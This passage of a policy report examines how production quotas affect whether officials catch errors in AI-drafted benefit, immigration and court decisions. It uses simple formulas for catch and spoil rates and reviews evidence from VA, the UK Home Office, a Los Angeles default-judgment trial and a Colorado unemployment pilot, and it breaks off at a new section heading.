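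The table's figures for the Board of Veterans' Appeals come from The War Horse, which reported that VA had raised the quota for its top attorneys. VA's spokesman said the increase reflected those attorneys' greater abilities. Even ten hours gives an attorney only 36 seconds a page for a 1,000-page file, including the time to write the decision.

The UK prime minister promised in December 2022 to triple the productivity of asylum decision makers. That leaves a third of the previous time for each case unless the Home Office removes some of the work.

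### What it costs to reject a draft

A reviewer who accepts a draft has finished the case. Rejecting it means finding the missing evidence, rewriting the reasons and perhaps holding another hearing, often for no extra credit toward the quota. SSA, for example, counts a case as one disposition no matter how many hearings it takes.

Judges in seven of GAO's 13 discussion groups said that fixing a poor draft from a staff writer can take hours. Some judges blamed the writers' own quota, a minimum that SSA had raised from 70 percent of the national average in 2017 to 95 percent in 2019. If writers save time by handing over worse drafts, judges have to spend more time editing. AI drafts with fewer mistakes could reduce that editing, but a judge may also sign a fluent draft sooner because it seems to need no changes.

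A simple inequality shows when checking a draft is worth the reviewer's while. Let p be the chance that the draft is wrong and s the chance that a check would reveal the error. The check takes c minutes, and redoing the work takes another r. If the reviewer lets the error through, there is a chance q that someone later traces it back, which costs the reviewer the equivalent of L minutes of work. Checking pays for the reviewer when:

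p × s × (q × L − r) > c

If q × L is smaller than r, checking never saves the reviewer time, however bad the drafts are, because fixing an error takes longer than the time the reviewer can expect to lose by ignoring it.

Suppose 10 percent of drafts are wrong, a check takes 30 minutes and catches 80 percent of errors, and redoing a wrong draft takes two hours. Suppose also that 5 percent of missed errors are later traced to the reviewer. Checking then saves the reviewer time only if each traced error would take up more than about 165 hours, or four weeks' work. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

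| Assumption | What a traced error must cost the reviewer |
|---|---|
| As above | 165 hours |
| Only 2% of drafts are wrong | 665 hours |
| Redoing the work earns full credit | 125 hours |
| A check takes 10 minutes | 82 hours |
| Auditors trace 20% of errors | 41 hours |

When drafts improve, reviewers have less reason to check them because most checks find nothing. An agency that improves its software may therefore have fewer wrong drafts but catch a smaller share of them. Giving reviewers credit for rejected drafts helps a little, but tracing more errors helps much more in this example.

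For the claimant and the public, the inequality uses the full harm of the error instead of q × L. A wrongful denial can deprive someone of years of benefits. Many checks that are a bad use of the reviewer's time are therefore still well worth making.

The chance that a quality reviewer catches a rater's error can be very low. VA checks three to five randomly chosen claims per rater each month, according to The War Horse. For a rater who finishes 60 claims a month, that would be 5 to 8 percent, and the reviewer could still miss an error in a claim they check. In one Philadelphia case, VA's quality reviewers looked at less than 1 percent of a senior official's work, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site.

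The inequality accounts only for reviewers' concern for their own time, but many also care a good deal about getting the answer right. Nineteen of the 54 judges in GAO's survey said working unpaid hours or giving up leave greatly affected whether they met the quota. The agency's output figures don't include those hours, so the quota looks more achievable than it is.

Quotas also favour whichever result is quickest to reach and least likely to be appealed or sent back, which isn't always a denial. A Social Security judge can award benefits in full without a hearing, and the claimant then has no reason to appeal. In fiscal 2010 these judges issued between 1 and 3,620 dispositions each, and their award rates ranged from 8.6 to 99.7 percent, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2017). At 3,620 a year, a judge has about 34 minutes per case. Staff of a House committee concluded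 in 2014 that pressure to meet the quota had led some judges to make improper decisions. In immigration court, the quickest result may be an order to remove someone who didn't appear.

An override is not a sure sign of careful review either. The VA Office of Inspector General (2026) examined cases in which claims processors had overridden VA's claims software. In one group of about 26,600 overrides, concerning repeat medical examinations and paying twice for the same symptoms, 37 percent were unwarranted or lacked a proper justification. The auditors blamed a lack of guidance and of regular quality reviews rather than quotas. But a processor in a hurry might dismiss a correct warning to save time, just as they might accept a wrong draft.

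### Evidence that speed costs accuracy

The Philadelphia case is an extreme example of rubber-stamping, though the accounts of it don't mention AI. In July 2024 someone told VA's Inspector General that a manager was letting a senior official "blindly" approve hundreds of disability decisions a day. The title of the Inspector General's 2025 report states its conclusion: *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands*. At 200 approvals a day, the official would have had less than two and a half minutes for each. Devlin has since told Congress that new monitoring flags unusually high output and triggers extra quality reviews, according to *Faster, Better, or Both?*, a newsletter from the consultancy The Nimitz Group. Such flags should catch someone who approves hundreds of decisions a day, but they won't catch a whole office that is working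 slightly too fast.

#### Streamlining at the Board of Immigration Appeals

The best-known example of a whole system speeding up comes from the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from US immigration judges. In 2002 the Justice Department let single members decide most appeals, which had once normally gone to panels of three. Members could often affirm the judge's decision without giving reasons. The Board cut its backlog, but the number of cases people took to the federal courts rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2001 to more than 12,000 in 2005. Part of the rise came from the Board deciding more cases, but the share of its decisions that people challenged also grew, from about 5 percent to about 25 percent.

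In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), the federal appeals court in Chicago reported that over the previous year it had reversed, at least in part, 40 percent of the 136 Board of Immigration Appeals decisions it reviewed on the merits. The rate was 18 percent in civil cases where the US government was defending a judgment.

This is good evidence that streamlining moved work from the Board to the courts, but weaker evidence that the Board was reaching the wrong result more often. The Chicago court gave no comparable figure from before 2002, and a decision without reasons is easier to overturn even if the result is right. Lawyers may also have filed more appeals because they no longer trusted the Board.

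The Board is now speeding up again. It completed nearly 46,400 cases in fiscal 2026, its highest total in 20 years. In February, EOIR's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) made the Board's review of the merits discretionary. Klahr and Wood (2026) report in *Immigration courts face pressure to move faster* that a federal judge blocked parts of the rule, including a cut in the appeal deadline from 30 days to 10, because the government had not taken public comment first.

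#### The Home Office's backlog drive

The UK Home Office had until the end of 2023 to clear its older asylum claims, and by 30 November it had cut them by 82 percent from the June 2022 level, to 18,366. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Neal (2024), then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that the Home Office had sacrificed routine quality checks to raise output.

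The Home Office counted a withdrawn claim as an outcome, and withdrawals made up 22 percent of all decisions from June 2022. Only one of those withdrawals went through formal quality assurance. Lawyers and charities gave Neal examples of people whose claims the Home Office had withdrawn because they had not returned a questionnaire they never received. A target for outcomes encourages this sort of shortcut, since a withdrawal closes a case without anyone deciding whether the claimant is in danger.

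New decision makers also began work with only part of the usual training, covering either interviews or decisions. Sixty percent of the decision makers who answered the inspectors' survey wanted to leave immediately or within a year, and they said that pressure to meet targets was affecting their mental health. High turnover means beginners make more of the decisions, so a quota can reduce accuracy even if each person takes as much care as before.

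Neal warned that poor refusals could add to the appeals queue, but the inspection did not measure how many decisions were wrong. Because the Home Office cut its quality checks during the drive, it also has less evidence of how the drive affected the quality of decisions. An agency planning a similar drive should keep checking a random sample of decisions throughout, since that is when it will most need the results.

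#### Immigration courts in 2026

US immigration courts held more than 1,300 mass preliminary hearings in June 2026, almost three times as many as a year earlier, according to data quoted in *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman, 2026). One judge may have 143 cases in a day (ABA Journal, *One judge, 143 cases a day*), or about three minutes each. Judges don't decide full asylum claims at these hearings, but people who miss one can be ordered removed immediately and lose their asylum claim. Many now get little more than a month's notice instead of about six months. Mobile Pathways, the nonprofit that supplied the data, says courts are closing valid claims without deciding them. The Justice Department says its judges handle all cases fairly and that delays hurt people with valid claims.

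The asylum denial rate reached 94 percent in June, but speed is only one possible cause. The government has dismissed more than 100 immigration judges, and Nehamas, McCann and colleagues (2026) found that those judges had granted asylum in 46 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for judges who stayed. Replacing judges can't explain the whole change. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026, and three quarters of them denied a larger share in the last year than in the first. Judges told Nehamas and colleagues that they felt pressure to order deportations or lose their jobs. That pressure might lead judges to deny more claims even if they had unlimited time.

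There is better evidence that judges' resources affect results. Across more than 1.5 million US removal proceedings, giving a judge one law clerk made a removal order 5.2 percentage points less likely and an asylum grant 4.4 points more likely. That doesn't establish which decisions were right. But the facts of a case don't depend on whether the judge has a clerk, so if the result does, some of the decisions must be wrong or very close calls.

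### Faster work without a measured loss

Some agencies have sped up with no measured loss of accuracy. At VA, the main current example, the three-month accuracy rate for individual issues rose from 90 percent in late 2024 to 94 percent in spring 2026, while claims moved faster.

An agency can also save time by giving reviewers more help. The share of full-time Social Security judges who met the quota reached 81 percent in fiscal 2019, after SSA hired almost 700 decision writers. SSA officials credited both the hiring and closer oversight of judges. Good drafts give a judge more time to read, and AI drafts could do the same if they were reliable.

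Another approach is to find cases that don't need a full review. During its backlog drive, the Home Office granted some claims without interviews, starting with nationalities that already had a grant rate of at least 95 percent. If its past decisions were right, even granting every such claim would have produced wrongful grants in at most about one case in twenty, and no wrongful refusals. The same shortcut would be much more dangerous for refusals, or for nationalities with mixed results.

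The old 700-case quota may also have been less demanding than its critics thought. Owen pointed out that immigration judges completed an average of about 958 cases each in fiscal 2024, when they had no individual quota. That is a fair reply to anyone who called 700 impossible, but it doesn't show that judges decided those cases well. The average also mixes uncontested cases with full asylum hearings, so it is a poor guide to the time for a difficult case.

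### The 2026 dispute over veterans' claims

VA says it has become faster and more accurate. Government Executive reported that Devlin told Congress in April that the average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days in January 2025 to 81, and that accuracy was the highest in two years. Devlin also said the appeal rate had stayed at about 11 percent. When Representative Mark Takano asked why denials had increased, Devlin disputed that they had and said grant rates were relatively stable.

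Critics give a different account of VA's claims processing. Katz (2026), in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, reported that pending higher-level reviews had doubled since President Trump took office. Katz also described Paul Rushing, an Army veteran whose denial letter cited a doctor's finding on a question the doctor had never evaluated and mentioned medical problems unrelated to him. Rushing concluded that VA had pasted text from another veteran's letter. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reported that VA employees said an automated tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told The War Horse that Automated Decision Support was "really hit or miss," helping Anderson finish more claims but often missing things.

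These accounts show that errors happen and how they look to veterans, but not whether errors are becoming more common, because reporters and lawyers hear mainly from people with a complaint. VA also had serious problems long before it had its current tools. IRE's *Accuracy isn’t priority as VA battles disability claims backlog* (2012) summarised an investigation that found errors in up to one in three cases and blamed an emphasis on speed.

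VA's own figures don't settle the matter either. The accuracy rate has risen since late 2024, as VA says, but only after falling from close to 97 percent in spring 2022. That fall may have been due more to inexperience than speed, since VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024. As they learn the job, accuracy should rise, which could hide some harm from working faster.

The fall in processing time doesn't prove that staff spend less time on each decision. In July, 80 percent of pending claims were waiting for evidence, according to FedScoop. If the same was true in January 2025, all the other stages took only about 28 of the 141 days, so more than half of the 60-day saving must have come from gathering evidence faster. VA may have done this with better software or by asking for less evidence. An auditor who reads only the file could easily miss the second possibility,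 because a record that VA never requested doesn't show up as a missing page.

In 2025, VA also raised mandatory overtime for claims processors from 20 to 25 hours a month. Overtime increases output without shortening the time spent on each claim, but tired staff may make more mistakes.

The doubling of pending reviews does not by itself show that the error rate rose. Suppose VA has 50,000 reviews pending and receives and completes 20,000 a month. If it then decides 20 percent more claims, review requests rise to 24,000 a month. If it still completes only 20,000, the pending total doubles in about a year, even though the error rate and the appeal rate have not changed. Veterans' use of the appeals system was also growing well before 2025. Supplemental claims rose from 50,102 in fiscal 2019, the first year of the current system, to 685,669 in fiscal 2025, according to CCK Law's *Seven Years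 of the Appeals Modernization Act*.

VA's steady appeal rate isn't conclusive for its side either, because veterans have up to a year to seek review.

#### Data that would decide it

Four kinds of data would help, and VA already collects at least some of each.

| Data | If VA is right | If its critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in claims for the same condition, decided by staff with similar experience | Steady or falling | Rising, especially where staff spend less time per claim |
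| Share of each month's decisions that veterans challenge and win on the same evidence | Steady | Rising |
| Missing records or medical examinations that VA should have obtained | Steady | Rising |
| Denial rates for similar claims | Steady | Rising without a change in the rules or evidence |

VA should publish these with error rates per issue and per claim, going back to at least 2022 so that neither side can choose a convenient starting point. Someone outside the benefits administration should recheck a random sample of the claims. The critics' case would be strongest if errors had risen most in offices where staff now spend the least time on each file. If accuracy had not fallen there either, it would be hard to blame speed.

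Comparing errors across medical conditions could help separate the effects of the software from those of overtime and new staff. VA first used Automated Decision Support for conditions linked to toxic exposure and has since extended it to more than 170 diagnostic codes. Auditors could compare errors for each code before and after VA introduced the tool, using codes still without it over the same months as a control. VA plans to add more conditions, and adding them in random order would make the comparison fairer.

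## Tests of whether reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

A quota can give reviewers good reasons to let a wrong draft through, but only a test can show how often they do. What matters in the end is the error rate of the decisions that go out. That depends on the share of drafts that are wrong (e), the catch rate (c) and the share of correct drafts that reviewers spoil by changing them (f):

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

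Suppose 9 percent of drafts are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the wrong drafts but introduce errors into 1 percent of the correct ones. Missed errors then affect 3.6 percent of decisions and new errors another 0.9 percent, for a final error rate of about 4.5 percent.

To judge whether the drafts are worth having, an auditor also needs the error rate of the same officials working without them (u). Drafting produces fewer errors than unaided work when:

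c > 1 − [u − (1 − e)f] ÷ e

The table below assumes that 9 percent of drafts are wrong.

| Unaided error rate | Catch rate needed if reviewers spoil 1% of correct drafts | Catch rate needed if they spoil 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88% | No catch rate is high enough |
| 3% | 77% | 97% |
| 5% | 55% | 75% |
| 8% | 21% | 41% |
| 10% | Any | 19% |

The same tool could therefore help an office full of beginners and harm one whose staff already make few mistakes.

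Spoiling correct drafts matters more as the software improves. Reviewers improve on the drafts only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × f. When 9 percent of drafts are wrong, reviewers must be about ten times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to spoil a correct one. If only 1 percent were wrong and reviewers behaved as in the first example, the final error rate would be 1.4 percent, and the agency would make fewer errors by issuing the drafts unread. Reviewers might well change fewer drafts if the drafts were that good, but an auditor should measure whether they do.

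All the rates must use the same definition of error. A faulty summary, for example, doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, so an auditor can't put the error rate for summaries into the formula and get the error rate for decisions.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

The most useful measurements come from debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, which deals with neither benefits nor immigration. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which the court may grant without hearing from the defendant. Only 6 percent of defendants in these cases respond, so the court's check of the creditor's paperwork is often the only protection they have. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of this human review, followed by a test of a generative AI assistant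 for it.

The audit covered 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts from the original lender. Three law students checked each case against guidelines the team had written with the court's judges and attorneys, and the majority answer counted as correct. They found that 4 percent of the cases had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10 percent, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32 percent contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment.

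The court's attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each case and must verify more than a dozen requirements. At about 55 pages per case, that is roughly four seconds a page. The law students doing the audit took 14 minutes per case. The court reviews as many as 30,000 such requests a year, so a 4 percent rate of major defects would mean about 1,200 judgments a year that it should have refused.

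The audit also gives a rough catch rate. The researchers drew 92 of the cases from requests for judgment, without choosing them by result. Six had major defects, and the court rejected none of those six. A creditor's request is much like a draft decision, because granting it is the easiest thing for the court to do. With so few defective cases, the true catch rate could be as high as about 39 percent, which is still well below the 60 percent in the example above.

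#### The trial with law students

Worledge and colleagues then recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, designed with one of the court's attorneys. They randomly assigned the students to review cases with or without the assistant. Both groups used the same checklist of seven requirements and had up to ten minutes per case. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to quotations in the case file.

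Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26 percent less time. Their confidence rose slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The published accuracy rates for each requirement give more detail on where the gain came from. They cover 204 case reviews, or 1,428 separate judgments, in each group. The counts below are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

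| Who decided | Wrong judgments out of 1,428 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 165 | 11.6% |
| Assistant alone | 104 | 7.3% |
| Students with the assistant | 90 | 6.3% |

A student who accepted all of the assistant's recommendations without reading them would have made far fewer errors than the unaided students. About four fifths of the improvement came from the assistant's greater accuracy, and the rest came from the students' own checking.

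The net gain was small because the students undid most of the benefit of their corrections by rejecting correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If "most" means 60 percent, they fixed about 62 of the 104, leaving 42. The other 48 errors in the last row must then have come from students rejecting correct recommendations, which gives a spoil rate of about 3.6 percent.

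There was also some automation bias. For every requirement, the two groups were compared on the cases the assistant got wrong. Some students accepted its wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly. The numbers were small, but the pattern appeared across requirements.

Overall accuracy also hides the difference between stopping a bad judgment and letting a good one through. The next table separates them.

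| Defect in the creditor's case | Cases with it | Defects caught: alone, with assistant | Valid cases wrongly rejected: alone, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 73%, 82% | 18%, 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61%, 94% | 7%, 9% |
| Needs an amendment | 44 | 86%, 89% | 31%, 18% |

With the assistant's help, reviewers caught only one more of the 11 cases with the most serious defects. They caught 17 of the 18 cases with wrong amounts, compared with 11 without it. For other cases, the main benefit was fewer false alarms. An agency could see a similar rise in accuracy from a drafting tool and still miss nearly as many wrongful denials as before.

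The unaided students caught 73 percent of the major defects, while the court had caught none of its six. The students had more time, and their checklist included an explicit question about each requirement, unlike the court's standard procedure. They also knew they were taking part in a study. An agency might gain a lot by giving reviewers a checklist and a few extra minutes before it buys any software.

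The trial lasted four hours, so it can't show whether people check less carefully after months with a tool that is usually right. It also doesn't show what would happen at the court's normal pace. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant might help more under a shorter time limit, because unaided reviewers would miss more. That is plausible, but a reviewer with four minutes may also stop opening the links.

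### Unemployment claims in Colorado

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with real adjudicators in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, though on a smaller part of the decision. Colorado's unemployment agency decides whether people who lost or left a job qualify for benefits. If the claimant and the employer disagree about what happened, an adjudicator sends one or both of them follow-up questions. A generative AI tool suggested topics and drafted these questions, but did not draft decisions. The adjudicator could edit, delete or add to the questions.

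Eight adjudicators worked through old claims from people who had quit their jobs, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Six quality assurance staff and senior managers compared drafts for the same claim side by side, without knowing whether a person or the tool had written them.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.8). Reviewers did not significantly prefer the drafts written with it (p = 0.37). Adjudicators using it asked slightly more questions, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8. On simple claims, it helped them quickly confirm that they had little to do. On complex claims, editing took up the time they saved on writing.

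The tool had no measurable effect on speed or average quality, but all eight adjudicators rated it as useful. Six said they would use it regularly, though only four thought it saved time. Based on a satisfaction survey alone, the agency would have had a strong case for buying it.

Comparing the tool only with the agency's past work would have been misleading too, because adjudicators in the trial improved on that work without the tool. The quality reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to those the agency had originally sent in 54 percent of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31 percent. Magesh and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement, but it rests on 90 comparisons and a p-value of 0.1, which would not meet the usual standard for significance. Reviewers also preferred the questions of adjudicators working without the tool to the originals, by 56 to 26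 percent. These adjudicators may have been better than average, or may have taken more care because researchers were watching. They also had no backlog to clear.

Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed, and the quality reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their unaided drafts had been worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. The tool may therefore help weaker adjudicators catch up. But the researchers identified only two such adjudicators, based on answers they gave after using the tool, so a new trial with beginners should test this.

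#### Editing a draft and catching an error

Magesh and colleagues found little evidence of automation bias. Adjudicators used 22 percent of the drafts without editing and replaced only 1 percent almost entirely. The quality reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions to the model's output, so the adjudicators improved the drafts on average.

That is good evidence against rubber-stamping in the trial, but it doesn't give a catch rate, because no one had marked which drafts were wrong. The 22 percent that went through unedited might have been the best drafts, or some might have lacked a crucial question. An adjudicator can also rewrite three questions and still miss that a fourth is needed. Auditors who use editing as a sign of careful review should check whether the edits fixed anything that mattered.

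The quality reviewers could judge only whether the questions looked good for the claim. Nobody sent the questions to claimants, so the trial can't show whether better ones would have changed any decisions.

### Asylum summaries in the UK

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes UK pilots of the Asylum Case Summarisation tool in ordinary asylum casework, run in two 8-week phases in 2024. Caseworkers in the test group logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without the tool logged 95. The test group reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72.

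Staff also checked the quality of a sample of decisions from each group. A similar proportion passed, and no decision failed for a reason related to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected quality.

The pilot could not show whether caseworkers would catch a faulty summary, because technical specialists first read every summary and removed the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. If the specialists found every fault, e was zero for the remaining cases and the catch rate drops out of the formula. That leaves only the risk that a good summary leads a caseworker to a worse decision. The pilot suggests that caseworkers given screened summaries did about as well as those given none.

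Even that conclusion is weak, because the pilot was small. If staff had checked all 429 decisions and found about 5 percent faulty in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would still be about 5 percentage points, so the pilot could have missed a doubling of the fault rate. Staff checked only some of the decisions, so the true margin is wider. Removing the faulty summaries may also have made the remaining cases easier. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by a digital rights organisation, points out that outsiders do not know how the faulty 9 percent of summaries were spread by nationality, language or complexity.

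Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) relays a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. If so, some errors got past the specialists' screening and caseworkers caught at least some of them, but a survey can't measure how many went unnoticed.

The evaluation tested for over-reliance by asking caseworkers whether the summary had influenced their decisions. None of the 11 interviewed felt that it had. This is very weak evidence, because people with automation bias generally don't know they have it. A much better test would have been to have someone independently read the full transcripts and compare them with the decisions.

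Caseworkers are still supposed to read the whole transcript, but Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the tool saves time only to the extent that they read the summary instead. That may be too strong, because the Home Office designed the tool partly to refamiliarise caseworkers with a case, and someone who has already read a transcript might need only a reminder. The pilot didn't record which pages caseworkers read, so it can't show whether they skipped a first reading or a rereading.

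The Home Office piloted a second generative AI tool, Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarises guidance on conditions in claimants' countries. It saved 37 minutes per case, again with no measured change in quality. That pilot did not measure how often caseworkers caught wrong answers either.

#### Faults after the rollout

Since April 2026, caseworkers have received summaries without that full screening. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July and failed 22 percent at a first check. Specialists then examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, or 15 percent of the original sample.

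The pilot and live checks used different standards, so the rise from 9 percent to 15 or 22 percent doesn't prove that the tool has got worse. The pilot removed summaries with missing information. According to Illingworth, a summary now fails only if it is factually inconsistent enough to score 2 or below, or isn't useful for getting to know the case. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a poor score on that alone can't fail it. The live figure could therefore exclude many of the faults that matter most in an asylum claim.

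Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* says that there is no quality assurance of the summaries. This presumably means that there are no routine checks, since the same briefing reports that the specialists sampled some summaries. It estimates that they checked about 0.3 percent, assuming a total of about 70,000 cases because the Home Office has not published the number of summaries.

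Caseworkers sent seven reports of bad summaries to a dedicated inbox in four months. If there really were 70,000 summaries and 15 percent were faulty, caseworkers received about 10,500 faulty ones. The inbox therefore can't serve as evidence that caseworkers are catching the faults. They may have caught more than they reported, though, since a busy caseworker might spot a mistake, rely on the transcript and never write to the inbox.

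It is also unclear whether the tool has sped up the system as a whole. Electronic Immigration Network reports a calculation by Open Rights Group that monthly asylum decisions since April were about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025. Staffing and the mix of cases could also have changed, so the drop doesn't show that the tool slowed anyone down.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Experimenters can knowingly give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. Few participants decide benefit or immigration claims, but the results help show when reviewers are likely to miss errors.

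Training seems to help people reject wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. The public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of all trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. The totals include trials in which the advice was right, so subtracting these percentages from 100 doesn't give the catch rate. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, so the spoil rate in the formula deserves as much attention as the catch rate. The experiment didn't test whether people noticed that information was missing.

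AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 percent, before and after seeing AI advice. The advice led them to change their answer in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38, so the changes made them slightly less accurate overall.

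The same experiment varied time pressure. The experts dropped correct answers for wrong advice about 7 percent of the time whether or not they were rushed, but their estimates were further off under time pressure. The sample was too small for a firm conclusion. If the pattern held for benefit decisions, a quota might make mistakes more serious without making them more frequent, and an audit that only counted errors would miss the difference.

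Some studies have found no general tendency to defer to automated recommendations. *‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and did not blindly trust the rest. This selectivity helps when an official's judgment is sound, but an examiner who already doubts a claimant may approve a draft that wrongly plays down the medical evidence, while immediately catching one that overstates it. Auditors should therefore measure catch rates separately for wrongful awards and wrongful denials.

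*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or gave experts a task unlike their real work. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks, and all four studies that found none were of this kind.

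The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier experiments arose because participants had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations. If so, reviewers may be less biased at agencies that give them time and reasons to check than at agencies where production quotas discourage checking.

The effort needed to make a correction matters even when the person can see the mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who felt more positive about AI also corrected fewer.

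### Which design features help

Links to the evidence are the most promising feature, though the proof is incomplete. The Los Angeles assistant first extracts quotations from the case file. The software then searches for each quotation in the original document and discards any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation only after this check. This prevents it from citing invented text, but it can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real quotation.

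Worledge and colleagues chose this design because of earlier experiments. In some of them, people became more likely to accept wrong recommendations when they saw an AI's free-form explanation, and less likely when they saw evidence they could check themselves. In another experiment, by Nielsen and colleagues, law students finished 30 percent faster, with no measured loss of quality, when AI highlighted relevant passages in legal complaints. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

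However, the Los Angeles trial had no group that received recommendations without links. It shows that the whole package helped, but not how much the links and the assistant's greater accuracy each contributed. Adding such a group would separate the two effects, and an agency could do this cheaply in its own trial.

The UK pilot tool gave no references to the transcript because its designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said the lack of references was why it saved them little time. Checking one sentence could mean searching 50 pages, and a caseworker is less likely to do that when the sentence seems plausible.

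The Los Angeles results also suggest which tasks suit this kind of help. Students made 62 percent fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt and 47 percent fewer when checking the last payment date. Both tasks require searching several pages for a fact that is quick to verify once found. Errors fell by only 5 percent when students compared two documents for consistency. Finding a date of injury in a medical file resembles the debt tasks, but deciding how much a claimant can lift does not, because checking the answer takes nearly as much judgment as producing it.

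A fixed list of questions can make some omissions visible. If the Los Angeles assistant can't find evidence for a requirement, it flags that requirement and the reviewer knows to look, whereas a free-form summary that leaves out an arrest looks complete. An asylum tool could answer set questions about arrests, threats and dates, with "not found" as a possible answer. It would still miss facts that no question covered.

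Showing evidence for and against each possible answer may help too. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this approach, called evaluative AI, on people choosing which legal provision applied to online content. The paper reports that when the AI was wrong, participants were 28 percentage points more accurate with evaluative AI than with conventional explanations.

That is a large effect, but it applies only to wrong drafts, and most drafts should be right. If 9 percent of drafts are wrong, a 28-point gain on them improves overall accuracy by about 2.5 points. A loss of 2.8 points on the correct drafts would cancel that improvement. An agency should therefore test the design on both correct and incorrect drafts, and record how much longer review takes.

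The simplest way to help caseworkers is still to make the AI more accurate. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food assistance, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

### The test that nobody has run

No public study has yet combined experienced officials, a real production quota and drafts that the researchers knew to be wrong.

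| Test | Reviewers | Time pressure | Wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles trial | Newly trained law students | Ten-minute limit, against the court's four | Known and included |
| Colorado trial | Working adjudicators | No backlog | Not identified |
| UK summary pilot | Working caseworkers | Not measured | Removed before use |
| Pathology experiment | Medical experts | Imposed by the researchers | Known and included |

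Combining these results to fill the gap would be risky. Experienced examiners know what a file should contain and might notice a missing record that a student would not. They might also stop looking after six months of good drafts. A quota could have little effect on an examiner who still notices missing records but a large effect on one who has stopped looking. The 60 percent catch rate in the worked example is therefore only an illustration, and an agency that uses its own figure in the formula should say where it came from.

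Agencies still need the test when they use newer software. The Los Angeles assistant used GPT-4.1, the UK tool GPT-4o and the Colorado tool a small version of Llama 3, all well behind current models. Newer models would probably produce fewer wrong drafts, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors as drafts improve, so an agency can't combine a new model's error rate with the catch rate from an old trial.

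A proper test needs only about 93 wrong drafts to estimate a catch rate of about 60 percent to within 10 points. If 9 percent of drafts are wrong, researchers would have to check about 1,030 drafts independently to find that many, or fewer if the agency plants some of the errors. Reviewers would have to work at their normal pace, get their normal credit for each case, and not know which drafts the researchers were studying. The agency would also need a way to stop any wrong decision before it reached a claimant.

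Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, the closest thing in preparation to a test of whether reviewers catch errors. It could show how review changes as people get used to the assistant under a real caseload. To measure the catch rate, the researchers will need to recheck cases the court grants as well as those it rejects, because the errors reviewers miss will be among the cases they approved.

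## Checking whether live review is real

Until an agency properly tests its reviewers, auditors have to work with what the live system records. A signature is almost no evidence of review, since a reviewer signs the same way after reading the whole file or none of it. Better evidence is what reviewers open and change, and how they respond to drafts that the auditor knows are wrong.

### A refusal that an officer had verified

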